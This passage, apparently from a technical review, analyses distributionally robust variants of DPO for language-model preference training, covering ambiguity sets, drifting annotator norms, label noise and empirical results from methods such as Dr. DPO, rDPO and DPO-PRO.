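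The algorithm avoids this problem by changing only the weights of records within each batch. It never adds new prompts, so it can't use the total variation ball's freedom to include them, which a KL ball lacks. In the reward model experiments, each processor handled 16 records at a time. If each processor computed its own weights, a radius of 0.2 would move 3.2 records' worth of weight from the easiest records to the hardest one, raising that record's share from 6% to 26%. At a radius of 1, the hardest record would get all the weight.

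Mandal and colleagues bound the difference between the batch objective and the full one by a multiple of $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, where $n$ is the batch size. This bound seems too optimistic for rare records. If one record in a million has a very high loss, the full ball with radius 0.2 can give it 20% of the weight, but only about one in 60,000 batches of 16 will contain it.

They trained 2B-parameter Gemma and 7B-parameter Mistral models on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They measured how often each model ranked the preferred response higher, on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on three other benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, HHH Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench consists of multi-turn conversations.

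| Model and test | Ordinary training | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma reward model, RewardBench | 72.3% | 72.9% | 61.0% |
| Mistral reward model, RewardBench | 79.3% | 78.8% | 69.1% |
| Gemma DPO, Unified-Feedback | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.2% |
| Gemma DPO, HHH Alignment | 69.2% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemma DPO, MT-Bench | 61.1% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Mistral DPO, Unified-Feedback | 69.5% | 70.1% | 71.5% |
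| Mistral DPO, HHH Alignment | 75.5% | 78.7% | 80.6% |
| Mistral DPO, MT-Bench | 67.7% | 69.4% | 72.1% |

The evidence for robust reward models is weak. The gain on Gemma was about as large as the standard error over five runs, and Mistral got slightly worse. Gemma improved on reasoning, from 66.8% to 71.4%, but fell on the harder chat comparisons, from 45.0% to 42.5%. In the one run with detailed results, most of the reasoning gain came from a single set of math comparisons. Mandal and colleagues say they don't know why robust training should help with reasoning.

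Robust DPO did better, especially with Mistral. But accuracy also rose on the familiar test data, where protection against a shift shouldn't help and might reduce accuracy. Giving more weight to badly ranked records may simply raise a score that counts correct rankings. The larger gains on the unfamiliar benchmarks could still come partly from protection against new prompts, though a KL ball might have given the same protection, since the algorithm only reweights existing records.

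A more direct test removed one source of data from the reward model's training set. Without the hh-rlhf comparisons about helpful and harmless behavior, a radius of 0.2 raised accuracy on HHH Alignment from 78.2% to 80.6% but lowered it on MT-Bench from 75.8% to 74.4%. Without conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, no radius improved on the ordinary model's 73.1% on MT-Bench. Reweighting the remaining data didn't reliably make up for the missing data.

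### Sets that vary only the inputs

If only prompts and responses change, an ambiguity set can hold people's choices on each pair fixed. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, developed this idea for prediction in general. Their set contains every subpopulation of inputs that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training population. In preference data, the input $X$ would be the prompt and the two responses. The worst-case loss is

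$$\min_\eta\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\eta\big)\Big]+\eta\right\}.$$

This is the average expected loss on the worst share $\alpha$ of inputs, where $\eta$ is the threshold that separates them from the rest. For a set over whole records, the formula is the same except that the loss on an individual record, $\ell$, replaces the expected loss for the input. The worst case over records is never lower than the worst case over inputs, because an adversary that selects individual records can pick out unusual labels.

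In the running example, the worst 10% of records are almost all labels for B, with an average loss of 2.00 under the policy that ordinary DPO learns. If the adversary can choose only inputs, it chooses contested pairs, but the labels on them keep their usual mix. The average loss is then 0.47, the true expected loss on those pairs.

The smaller set is the right one if only the mix of prompts changes, but it can't represent the change of annotators in the example, which raises the loss on contested pairs to 0.96. Duchi and colleagues consider it natural to hold labels fixed for each input in human annotation, but this works only if the group of annotators stays the same. They also offer an extension that lets a hidden variable change the expected loss on an input by up to $\delta$. In the running example, group membership is such a variable, and $\delta$ would have to be at least 1.09 to cover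 the minority's loss of 1.56. As $\delta$ grows, the method approaches the set over whole records.

The expected loss for each input is easiest to estimate with many labels per pair. Duchi and colleagues prove an error bound that depends on the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of labels per input, so three to five annotators per pair provide little assurance. With one label per input, their method instead assumes that similar inputs have similar expected losses, and averages out some of the noise between them. For text, this again requires a distance that matches human judgment.

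Duchi and colleagues compare their method with Wasserstein balls that assign infinite transport cost to changing a label. Both let only the inputs shift, but their method holds the label probabilities fixed for each input, while a record moved within the Wasserstein ball keeps its old label. This difference matters for preference data because people might choose differently at the new input.

In one test, they trained a linear model to predict quality ratings from the chemical properties of 1,500 red wines, then tested it on white wines. The method that varied only inputs had lower losses than both ordinary training and a robust method that varied whole records, on the white wines overall and on their worst-off subgroups of every size tested. White wines are not a subpopulation of red ones, so the method's set of distributions didn't formally contain this shift. The result suggests that such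 a set can help with unfamiliar inputs too, although the theory doesn't guarantee it.

A test on predicting whether convicts would commit another crime had a similar outcome. Duchi and colleagues split the data by seven attributes, such as age and race, and measured the error on the worse-off side of each split. The stricter of two robust methods over whole records increased this error by 4.0 to 10.9 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The inputs-only method, with the better of two smoothness settings, reduced it by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six of the splits and increased it by 0.4 on the seventh. Robust methods over whole records did help in a third test, on judging how similar two words are. They nearly halved the error on the hardest 5% of word pairs, and the inputs-only method reduced it further.

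### Responses from a changing policy

Training itself shifts the responses. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, but as the policy changes, its responses become less like those in the data. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so even a slight change in style produces a large total. If the policy differs from the model that wrote the data by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the divergence is 5 nats for a 500-token response and 10 nats for a pair of such responses written independently, compared with 0.31 nats for the change in coding prompts. A ball of radius 10 around the population would let the adversary put all its weight on any 0.005% of the records, so training would have to guard against almost every shift at once.

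Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared how well DPO-trained policies and ordinary reward models trained on the same preferences rank unfamiliar responses, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The DPO policies tended to be less accurate than the reward models when the responses were paraphrased or translated, but about as accurate or better on math and code. So for DPO, new wording in the responses can be a bigger problem than a new topic.

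Their explanation is that an ordinary reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which can be similar for two paraphrases, while DPO's score comes from the probabilities of the individual tokens. Raising the probability of one response may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. DPO would therefore benefit from protection against small changes in wording, but a KL ball around the dataset doesn't contain the new wordings, and WDPO's penalty represents them only partly.

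Good rankings also don't guarantee good responses. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. On new networks, its implicit reward ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but the model couldn't write any correct routes. A policy can therefore have a low DPO loss on every distribution in a ball and still write poor responses.

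### Can developers control prompts and responses?

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues for protecting only the labels because developers control the prompts and responses. It also argues that an adversary over whole records can put weight on prompts and responses that would hardly ever occur, which makes training too cautious. The wine and recidivism tests support this second reason, but they favor varying the inputs rather than the labels.

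The argument about control is stronger for responses than for prompts. A developer can generate new responses from the current policy at any time, which addresses the shift more directly than using a larger radius. But the developer can collect recent user prompts only after the prompts have begun to change.

New responses also need new judgments, which often come from a reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which a reward model was right 72.3% of the time on familiar prompts and responses. Its accuracy fell to 65.7% when the experimenters replaced some words in the responses with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the prompts. Random words only crudely approximate a policy's new style, but the survey also reports that DPO-trained reward models lost up to 7% in accuracy on responses from a different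 policy.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* combines new responses with a small ball. At each step, the current policy writes responses, and the adversary reweights short spans of them. The centre of the ball therefore moves with the policy, so the radius doesn't have to cover the shift in responses. The KL version used a radius of 0.01 nats, which lets the adversary delete about 1% of the spans. Compared with the same method without robust weighting, accuracy rose by up to 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500, whose competition problems are harder than the grade-school benchmark closest to the training data. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the KL version was 2.4 points worse. The method still depended on old judgments, because part of the reward came from a DPO model trained on a fixed preference dataset.

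Collecting new labels where the existing models are least reliable would address this more directly. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched a large pool of unlabeled prompts for cases where two reward models disagreed most, and obtained judgments only for those. They used the results to rank reward models and found systematic failures on unfamiliar prompts. A developer could run the same search on recent user prompts and send the disputed cases to annotators. The new records would join the dataset, where even a KL ball could give them more weight.

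## Can a ball represent norms that drift over time?

If users are growing tired of flattery, their labels will probably keep shifting in the same direction each year. The change accumulates for as long as the model stays in use. It also affects related labels together, because someone who has come to dislike flattery will dislike it in replies about both poems and business plans. A ball with a fixed radius only limits how far the new distribution lies from the old one, so it can't express the shift's direction, its growth over time, or its shared effect on related labels.

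In the running example, suppose that changing norms lower the share choosing A on contested pairs from 0.82 to 0.50. The KL divergence from the training population is 0.079 nats, the same as for the change of annotators. But a ball of that radius also includes drift in the opposite direction, even to unanimous support for A, whose divergence is only 0.060 nats. A developer who knew that A was losing support couldn't express that through the radius.

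A fixed radius also covers steady drift only for a limited time. Suppose support for A on contested pairs falls by two percentage points a month after training:

| Months after training | Share choosing A on contested pairs | KL divergence in nats | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.006 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.022 | 4.8% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.079 | 9.6% |

The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the elapsed time, so doubling the radius of a KL ball extends the period it covers by only about 40%. Doubling the radius doubles the period for an ordinary Wasserstein ball and quadruples it for an order-2 Wasserstein ball. In each case, the larger ball also admits more changes unrelated to the drift. The adversary picks individual records by their losses or margins, and the ball does not require the labels on flattering replies to change together.

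### Giving recent records more weight

If norms began to drift before data collection ended, the newest records already show part of the change, and a developer can give them more weight. The result is a reweighted dataset, so a large enough KL ball contains it. Using only the latest 20% of the records gives a divergence of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats, by the $\ln(1/a)$ rule. Smoother weights cost less. If records arrive at a steady rate and their weights grow exponentially by a factor of $e^k$ from the oldest to the newest, the divergence from equal weights is

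$$\ln\frac{k}{e^k-1} + \frac{k\,e^k}{e^k-1} - 1,$$

which is 0.65 nats for $k=5$. The table compares several schemes. The last column gives the number of equally weighted records that would provide the same precision, as a share of the dataset.

| Weights | KL divergence in nats | Average age of a record, as a share of the collection period | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 50% | 100% |
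| Rising linearly from zero | 0.19 | 33% | 75% |
| Rising exponentially by a factor of $e^5$ | 0.65 | 19% | 39% |
| Latest half only | 0.69 | 25% | 50% |
| Latest 20% only | 1.61 | 10% | 20% |

These divergences are large compared with the preference changes that the weights recover. Suppose support for A on contested pairs fell steadily from 0.94 to 0.70 during data collection, averaging 0.82. Support is then 0.724 in the latest 20% of records and 0.746 under the exponential weights. If the records had no dates, lowering support from 0.82 to 0.724 would require a divergence of only 0.008 nats. Nearly all of the 1.61 nats comes from discarding old records, regardless of their labels.

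A developer who wants to favor recent records should set the weights directly instead of enlarging the ball. With a radius of 1.61, the adversary would put its weight on the 20% of records with the highest losses, which may be no more recent than the rest.

### Drift beyond the data

Weighting by date can only average the choices that annotators made at different times. If $p_t$ is the share choosing A at time $t$, and $w_t$ is the total weight on records from that time, then

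$$\min_t p_t \;\le\; \sum_t w_t\, p_t \;\le\; \max_t p_t.$$

In the example, support for A is 0.70 even in the newest records, so no weighting by date can bring it down to 0.50. If the data took a year to collect and support for A kept falling at the same pace, it would reach 0.50 about ten months after collection ended.

A KL ball of radius 0.079 does reach 0.50, because it can also raise the weight on labels for B from every period. But as with a missing group of annotators, reweighting cannot add a view that none of the original annotators held.

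A Wasserstein ball with a finite distance between labels does contain such a view. Its adversary may even choose it, since unanimous pairs usually have the largest margins. But annotators are also unanimous about correct arithmetic, and the adversary can't distinguish those judgments from the unanimous ones people might later abandon.

### Non-stationary DPO

The method in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, non-stationary DPO, uses the dates directly. It assumes a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards change over time, and multiplies each record's loss by a discount that depends on its age:

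$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma(m_i).$$

Here $t_i$ is the date of record $i$, $T$ is the present, $m_i$ is the margin and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. In several experiments $\gamma$ was 0.95 and the data covered 100 time steps, so the newest records had about 160 times the weight of the oldest. The KL divergence of these weights from equal weights was 0.67 nats.

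The theory covers policies whose scores are linear in $d$ features of the prompt and response, with a parameter vector $\theta_t$ that may move over time. It limits the total movement to a "variation budget":

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\| \le B_T.$$

Unlike a ball, this assumption captures that movement adds up over time and that a change in $\theta$ affects all pairs with similar features together. But the budget allows the whole change to happen in a single step, and it doesn't fix a direction, which the method learns from the dates on the records.

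If prompts and responses stay fixed, a KL ball can contain every drift that the budget $B_T$ allows. When feature vectors have length at most $L$ and the DPO strength is $\beta$, the drift changes the true log-odds on any pair by at most $2\beta L B_T$. The KL divergence between two Bradley-Terry labels is at most one eighth of the squared change in log-odds, so a radius of $(\beta L B_T)^2/2$ around the preferences at any one date is enough. The ball also contains many changes that no change in $\theta$ could produce, such as opposite shifts on two pairs with identical features.

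With the recommended discount, $\gamma = 1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, the policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most order $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound shrinks with more data only if total drift $B_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. If norms change at a constant speed and records arrive at a constant rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the bound grows too.

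The experiments all simulated the drift:

- In a small artificial problem, preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually for 33 and then stayed fixed again. Accuracy on current preferences remained above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worse.
- In a test on opinion surveys, the labels moved gradually from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. A 7B Llama model reached over 60% accuracy with the discount and around 55% without it. Adding the date to the prompt instead made little difference.
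- In a third test, one reward model labeled the older records and another labeled the newer ones. Discounting gained up to about 20 percentage points when the change was recent and the two reward models disagreed on most records. When they disagreed on 70% of the records or fewer, the two methods performed about equally well.

The weights explain much of the third result. With the change at step 81, only 20% of the records had new labels, but $\gamma = 0.95$ gave them 65% of the weight. The new labels therefore outweighed the old ones even if the two reward models disagreed on every record.

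In all these tests, the newest training records already reflected the preferences used for evaluation, so the results don't apply to norms that keep changing after training. In other experiments, on helpfulness and safety, the formula for $\gamma$ used the true date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know. *PEARL* (2026), a more recent method for users whose preferences change, also relies on simulated changes. The paper notes that real drift is typically gradual, but its main experiments invert some users' preferences instantly, and a gentler test spreads the inversion over three rounds.

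### Moving the centre of a Wasserstein ball

Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, combine recency weights with a Wasserstein ball. They assume that the distribution $j$ periods ago lies within a known distance of the next period's distribution, for example $j\rho$ if drift is linear, and centre the ball on the weighted data. Putting more weight on recent records reduces the effect of drift but also the effective sample size. For an order-1 ball of radius $r$ and linear drift, the weights that give their best guarantee decrease linearly with a record's age and reach zero at $r/\rho$ periods.

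In the running example, a fall of two points a month reverses 0.6% of all labels, so $\rho$ is $0.006k$, where $k$ is the distance assigned to reversing a label. With a radius of $0.096k$, only records less than 16 months old would count.

Keehan and colleagues show that the radius can't shrink to zero however much data the developer collects, because the next distribution may differ from every earlier one. Their guarantee covers only the next period, so a developer who plans to use a model for a year needs a radius that allows for a year of drift. The guarantee also becomes very weak for data with as many dimensions as text embeddings. Their experiments concern a shop's stock orders. The ball still extends equally in all directions from its new centre, so it allows a return to old norms as readily as further change.

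### How much do real preferences drift?

The largest body of real evidence comes from votes on Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could choose either response, call a tie or say that both were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been, but the same voters also became harsher over time, so a changing mix of voters can't explain the whole rise.

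This drift had a consistent direction and affected many models together. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly changes seen on other models' pairs, the average trend on a model's own pairs fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

But DPO learns from which response won, and that hardly changed. Among votes with a winner in 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of the time, with no trend. The 95% interval for the change over more than seven months ran from a 1.9-point fall to a 1.9-point rise. Even a 1.9-point change would be a KL divergence of only 0.0008 nats, compared with 0.021 nats for the rise in "both are bad" votes on the 14 pairs. However, opposite changes on individual pairs could cancel out in the pooled share. The data also lack the text of the responses, so they can't show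 whether voters changed their minds about length, flattery or refusals.

Two experiments followed people's reactions to particular styles, with mixed results. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with warmer or colder versions of a model every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, while helpfulness ratings stayed stable. Labels from first encounters may therefore overstate how much people will like a warm style after a month.

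Flattery didn't wear off in the same way. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those who talked with a flattering model felt increasingly understood by it, while their other ratings of the conversations stayed flat or fell slightly. In both experiments, each participant used only one version of the model, so the ratings don't directly measure how people would choose between two responses.

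Using a model can itself cause drift. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) reports a 28-day study in which daily personal conversations with an AI made participants more willing to discuss personal issues with an AI rather than a human. Records that annotators wrote before a model existed can't show its effect. A ball has an advantage here because the adversary responds to the current policy. If the radius is large enough, the worst-case loss also covers changes that the policy causes.

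Drift is hard to distinguish from inconsistency in repeated annotations. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants changed their answer to the same question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on harder questions. These rates could occur without any drift, because the share of people choosing each patient stays the same if as many switch from A to B as from B to A.

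There were some signs of real change, though. For the least consistent participants, models trained on one session generally became worse at predicting answers as time passed. Other participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which could mean they had settled on a view or were tired. Discounting old records helps if they had settled on a view, but could do harm if they were tired.

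People may also revise a judgment once they have acted on a response. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial with eight participants in which, when participants' trust later changed, it mostly fell. A dataset of immediate reactions would miss such revisions even if it were recent.

To choose a discount or a radius, a developer would need to have comparable people judge the same saved pairs of responses a year or more apart, which none of these studies did. If choices between responses are as stable as the Arena votes suggest, weights that rise by a factor of $e^5$ reduce the effective sample size by about 60% for little benefit. The loss may be tolerable, since *Right Now, Wrong Then* found that discounting matched ordinary DPO's accuracy when preferences had not drifted.

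## Is label noise a shift that a ball should cover?

With label noise, the mistakes are in the dataset at the centre of the ball, while the model's users still have the preferences that the developer wanted to record. The policy should learn those clean preferences rather than guard against them.

### The clean preferences are close, but so are coin flips

Suppose annotators mark the wrong response at random 20% of the time. If $C$ is the clean distribution and $R$ is the same distribution with every label reversed, the recorded distribution is $O = 0.8\,C + 0.2\,R$. Every record's probability under $O$ is then at least 0.8 times its probability under $C$, so

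$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C \,\|\, O) = \sum_z C(z)\ln\frac{C(z)}{O(z)} \le \ln\frac{1}{0.8} = 0.22 \text{ nats}.$$

The divergence equals this bound if everyone agrees about every pair, and is smaller otherwise. With 20% noise in the training labels of the running example, the divergence is 0.10 nats. In a dataset with one label per pair, reweighting can only delete the wrong labels, which also gives a divergence of 0.22 nats.

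A moderate KL ball thus contains the clean preferences. Unfortunately, it may also contain a distribution in which every label is a coin flip. The table gives both divergences from the recorded distribution when everyone agrees about every pair:

| Share of labels reversed at random | KL to the clean preferences, in nats | KL to coin flips, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
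| 30% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.02 |

A policy with no preferences has a loss of 0.69 on every record, and any other policy has a higher average loss when the labels are coin flips. So if the ball contains the coin flips, the best robust policy has no preferences. In this setting, once the noise rate reaches 20%, every KL ball that contains the clean preferences also contains the coin flips.

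At lower noise rates, the policy still learns something, but less than from ordinary DPO. With 10% noise, ordinary DPO would give the right response a probability of 0.90, compared with only 0.74 for robust training over the smallest ball that contains the clean preferences.

In the running example with 20% noise, coin flips are 0.14 nats away. A developer who knew only the noise rate and chose a radius of 0.22 would therefore train a policy with no preferences. A radius of 0.10 just reaches the clean preferences, but the adversary uses it to move further away from them. Against the policy that ordinary DPO learns from the noisy labels, its choice is:

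| Share choosing A | Clean | Recorded | Worst case in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested pairs | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Contested pairs | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The adversary gives more weight to records with high losses, and many of these records are mislabeled. On uncontested pairs, 83% of the recorded labels for B are wrong. The reweighting raises the total share of wrong labels from 20% to 35%.

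A Wasserstein ball has the same problem. Wrong labels on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have negative margins, so the ball's adversary leaves them unchanged and reverses correct labels instead.

### Dr. DPO uses the best case

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed a method called Dr. DPO that also uses a KL ball around the dataset. Its loss is

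$$-\tau \ln \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{-\ell/\tau}\big] = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] + \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\Big\},$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss on a record and $\tau$ is a temperature, which the paper writes as $\beta'$. The minimum is at weights proportional to $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, and substituting these weights gives the left-hand side. KLDPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses $e^{+\ell/\tau}$ instead. If one record has a margin of 2 and another a margin of −2, Dr. DPO at a temperature of 1 gives the second record 0.14 times the weight of the first, whereas KLDPO would give it 7.4 times the weight.

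Wu and colleagues optimize for the best case in the ball, though they describe it as the worst case. They maximize the average log-likelihood over the ball, which minimizes the loss because the log-likelihood is the negative of the loss. In their example, two records have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and the method changes their weights from 1 and 1 to about 2 and 0. This reduces the total loss from 1.1 to about 0.2, whereas a worst case could never reduce it. The same sign error affects their theoretical guarantee, because the proof gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood on the clean distribution and therefore a lower bound on the loss.

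The best case is a sensible choice for noise, because a label that contradicts an otherwise accurate policy is often wrong. Dr. DPO also makes the policy more confident. If a share $p$ of the labels on a pair favor A and the policy can fit every pair, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a best margin of

$$m = \frac{\tau}{\tau-1}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad (\tau > 1).$$

A temperature of 2 therefore doubles the margin that ordinary DPO learns. In the running example with 20% noise, this gives A a probability of 0.92 on uncontested pairs and 0.83 on contested ones, close to the clean shares of 0.95 and 0.82. But at the recommended temperature of 1, no finite margin is best, and the policy's probability for the majority's choice keeps rising as training continues.

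That is harmful when the minority's labels reflect real preferences. If the original labels in the running example contain no mistakes, a temperature of 2 raises the margin on contested pairs from 1.52 to 3.03. When the minority grows to half of the users, the deployment loss on those pairs is 1.56, compared with 0.96 for ordinary DPO. A method that protects against noise can therefore make a policy more vulnerable to a change in population.

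Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, by reversing a random share of the training labels. They trained the 2.8B-parameter Pythia model and measured how often it ranked the preferred response higher on the test data:

| Labels reversed | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% |
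| 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO was more accurate than DPO at every noise level, but its accuracy fell by almost as much. GPT-4 also compared each model's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% without added noise to 61.7% with 40% of labels reversed, while DPO's fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. Wrong labels shouldn't improve a policy, so the rise suggests that the win rate is imprecise or reflects something other than learning the labels.

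*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) supports the basic result in a separate comparison. Reversing 40% of labels lowered DPO's win rate against the model before preference training by 16 to 19 percentage points across four settings, and lowered Dr. DPO's by 4 to 12 points.

Dr. DPO's advantage on the original data is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues attribute it to noise already in the dataset, but more confident training could have the same effect. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a related method that gives less weight only to records the policy contradicts. With 10% to 30% of the labels wrong, this method had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO trained on clean labels, so part of the gain seems unrelated to removing mistakes.

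*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a method first called winsorized DPO (wDPO), softly caps the contribution of the highest losses. Winsorizing means replacing extreme values with less extreme ones instead of discarding them, so the policy can still learn from difficult but correct records. The method also weakens updates that conflict with the policy's ranking, but only after the policy has begun to learn.

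According to a theorem in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025), a wrong label keeps some influence on Dr. DPO however strongly the policy contradicts it, whereas its influence on the paper's own method, Hölder-DPO, falls to zero. But Dr. DPO's loss implies that a record's influence is proportional to $\sigma(-m)\,\sigma(m)^{1/\tau}$, which also falls to zero as the margin becomes very negative. The factor $\sigma(m)^{1/\tau}$ matches the one in the paper's analysis of Hölder-DPO. The theorem would hold if each record formed a batch of its own, because the record's weight would then always be 1.

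Hölder-DPO did perform better in the paper's experiments. With 40% of labels reversed in a multilingual dataset, an 8B model trained with it won 63.1% of comparisons, against 60.6% for Dr. DPO and 58.0% for DPO.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If the developer knows how often labels are wrong, no ball is necessary. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a corrected loss, rDPO, for labels that are wrong at random with probability $\varepsilon$:

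$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the clean label has margin $m$, annotators record it with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and its reverse with probability $\varepsilon$. In the average of the corrected loss, the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, and $\ell(m)$ has the coefficient

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = 1.$$

The average therefore equals the DPO loss on the clean label. In the running example with 20% noise, rDPO recovers the clean shares of 0.95 and 0.82.

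The correction makes each record less informative. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many records as DPO does with clean labels. This factor is 2.8 for 20% noise and 25 for 40%.

In a test on generating positive movie reviews, with 40% of the training labels reversed, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99 after 1,000 steps. DPO reached 0.88 on the same noisy labels and 0.99 on clean ones. A second test used Anthropic HH without added noise and assumed an error rate of 10%. Preference training improved a 7B Llama model's win rate by 51.2% with rDPO and 45.8% with DPO. In practice, the developer has to estimate the error rate or choose it by trial and error.

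A ball around each label does the opposite of this correction. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, let an adversary replace a share $\rho$ of each recorded ranking with any other ranking of the same responses. This is a total variation ball around the label. They prove that the worst ranking is the reverse of the policy's own order, so sorting the responses finds it without checking every possible order. For two responses, the identity $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$ reduces the robust loss and rDPO's loss to

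$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(m) = \ell(m) + \rho\,\max(0,m), \qquad \hat\ell(m) = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

The robust loss penalizes a large margin in favor of the recorded label, while rDPO's loss rewards it.

Which loss is better depends on whether the policy generalizes or memorizes. Suppose people would agree about every pair, but 20% of the labels are wrong. If many records are so similar that the policy gives them all the same margin, rDPO learns that the right response always wins. Ordinary DPO gives the right response a probability of 0.80, and the robust loss with $\rho = 0.2$ gives it 0.64. If the policy instead memorizes each label separately, the robust loss gives every recorded label a probability of 0.80, which is how often the labels are right. Ordinary DPO becomes ever more certain of every label, including the wrong ones, and rDPO does so faster.

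A ball can help against noise by keeping the policy from becoming overconfident in labels when the data has no similar ones to compare them with, but it can't recover the clean preferences. Wu, Qian and colleagues found that their correction helped most when the errors followed a pattern, especially when they were severe errors at the top of the ranking.

### DPO-PRO

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* proposes DPO-PRO, which allows only the label probabilities to change. For each pair, let $q$ be the recorded probability that A wins, for instance the share of annotators who chose it. The adversary may replace $q$ with any probability $p$ inside a chi-squared ball:

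$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

The loss on the pair is linear in $p$, so the worst case is at the edge of the ball. If the policy favors A, the adversary chooses

$$\hat p = \max\big\{0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\},$$

and if the policy favors B, it raises $q$ by the same amount, up to a maximum of 1. This solution requires almost no extra computation. Unless the probability reaches 0 or 1, it adds a penalty of $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\,|m|$ to the DPO loss. The penalty discourages a large margin in either direction, most strongly when annotators are evenly split.

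In the original running example, a ball would need a radius of 0.69 to cover the fall from 0.82 to 0.50 on contested pairs. The largest radius in the paper's experiments, 0.1, covers a fall only to 0.70. With 20% noise, the recorded share on uncontested pairs is 0.77, while the clean share is 0.95. A radius of 0.18 is enough to contain the clean share, but the adversary moves the recorded share the same distance in the other direction, to 0.59.

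If each pair has only one binary label, $q$ is always 0 or 1, so the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. The same happens on pairs where all annotators agree. The paper suggests replacing a label of 1 with a slightly lower number if the developer still wants some protection. Reward models and repeated queries to an AI judge can also provide intermediate probabilities, but both can assign high probability to the wrong label.

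The paper's main test uses UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons. A reward model supplied the true probabilities $q^*$, and the experimenters trained a small Phi-3 model on the mixture $(1-\alpha)q^* + \alpha(1-q^*)$, which simulates reversing a share $\alpha$ of the labels. The same reward model then compared the trained model's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset:

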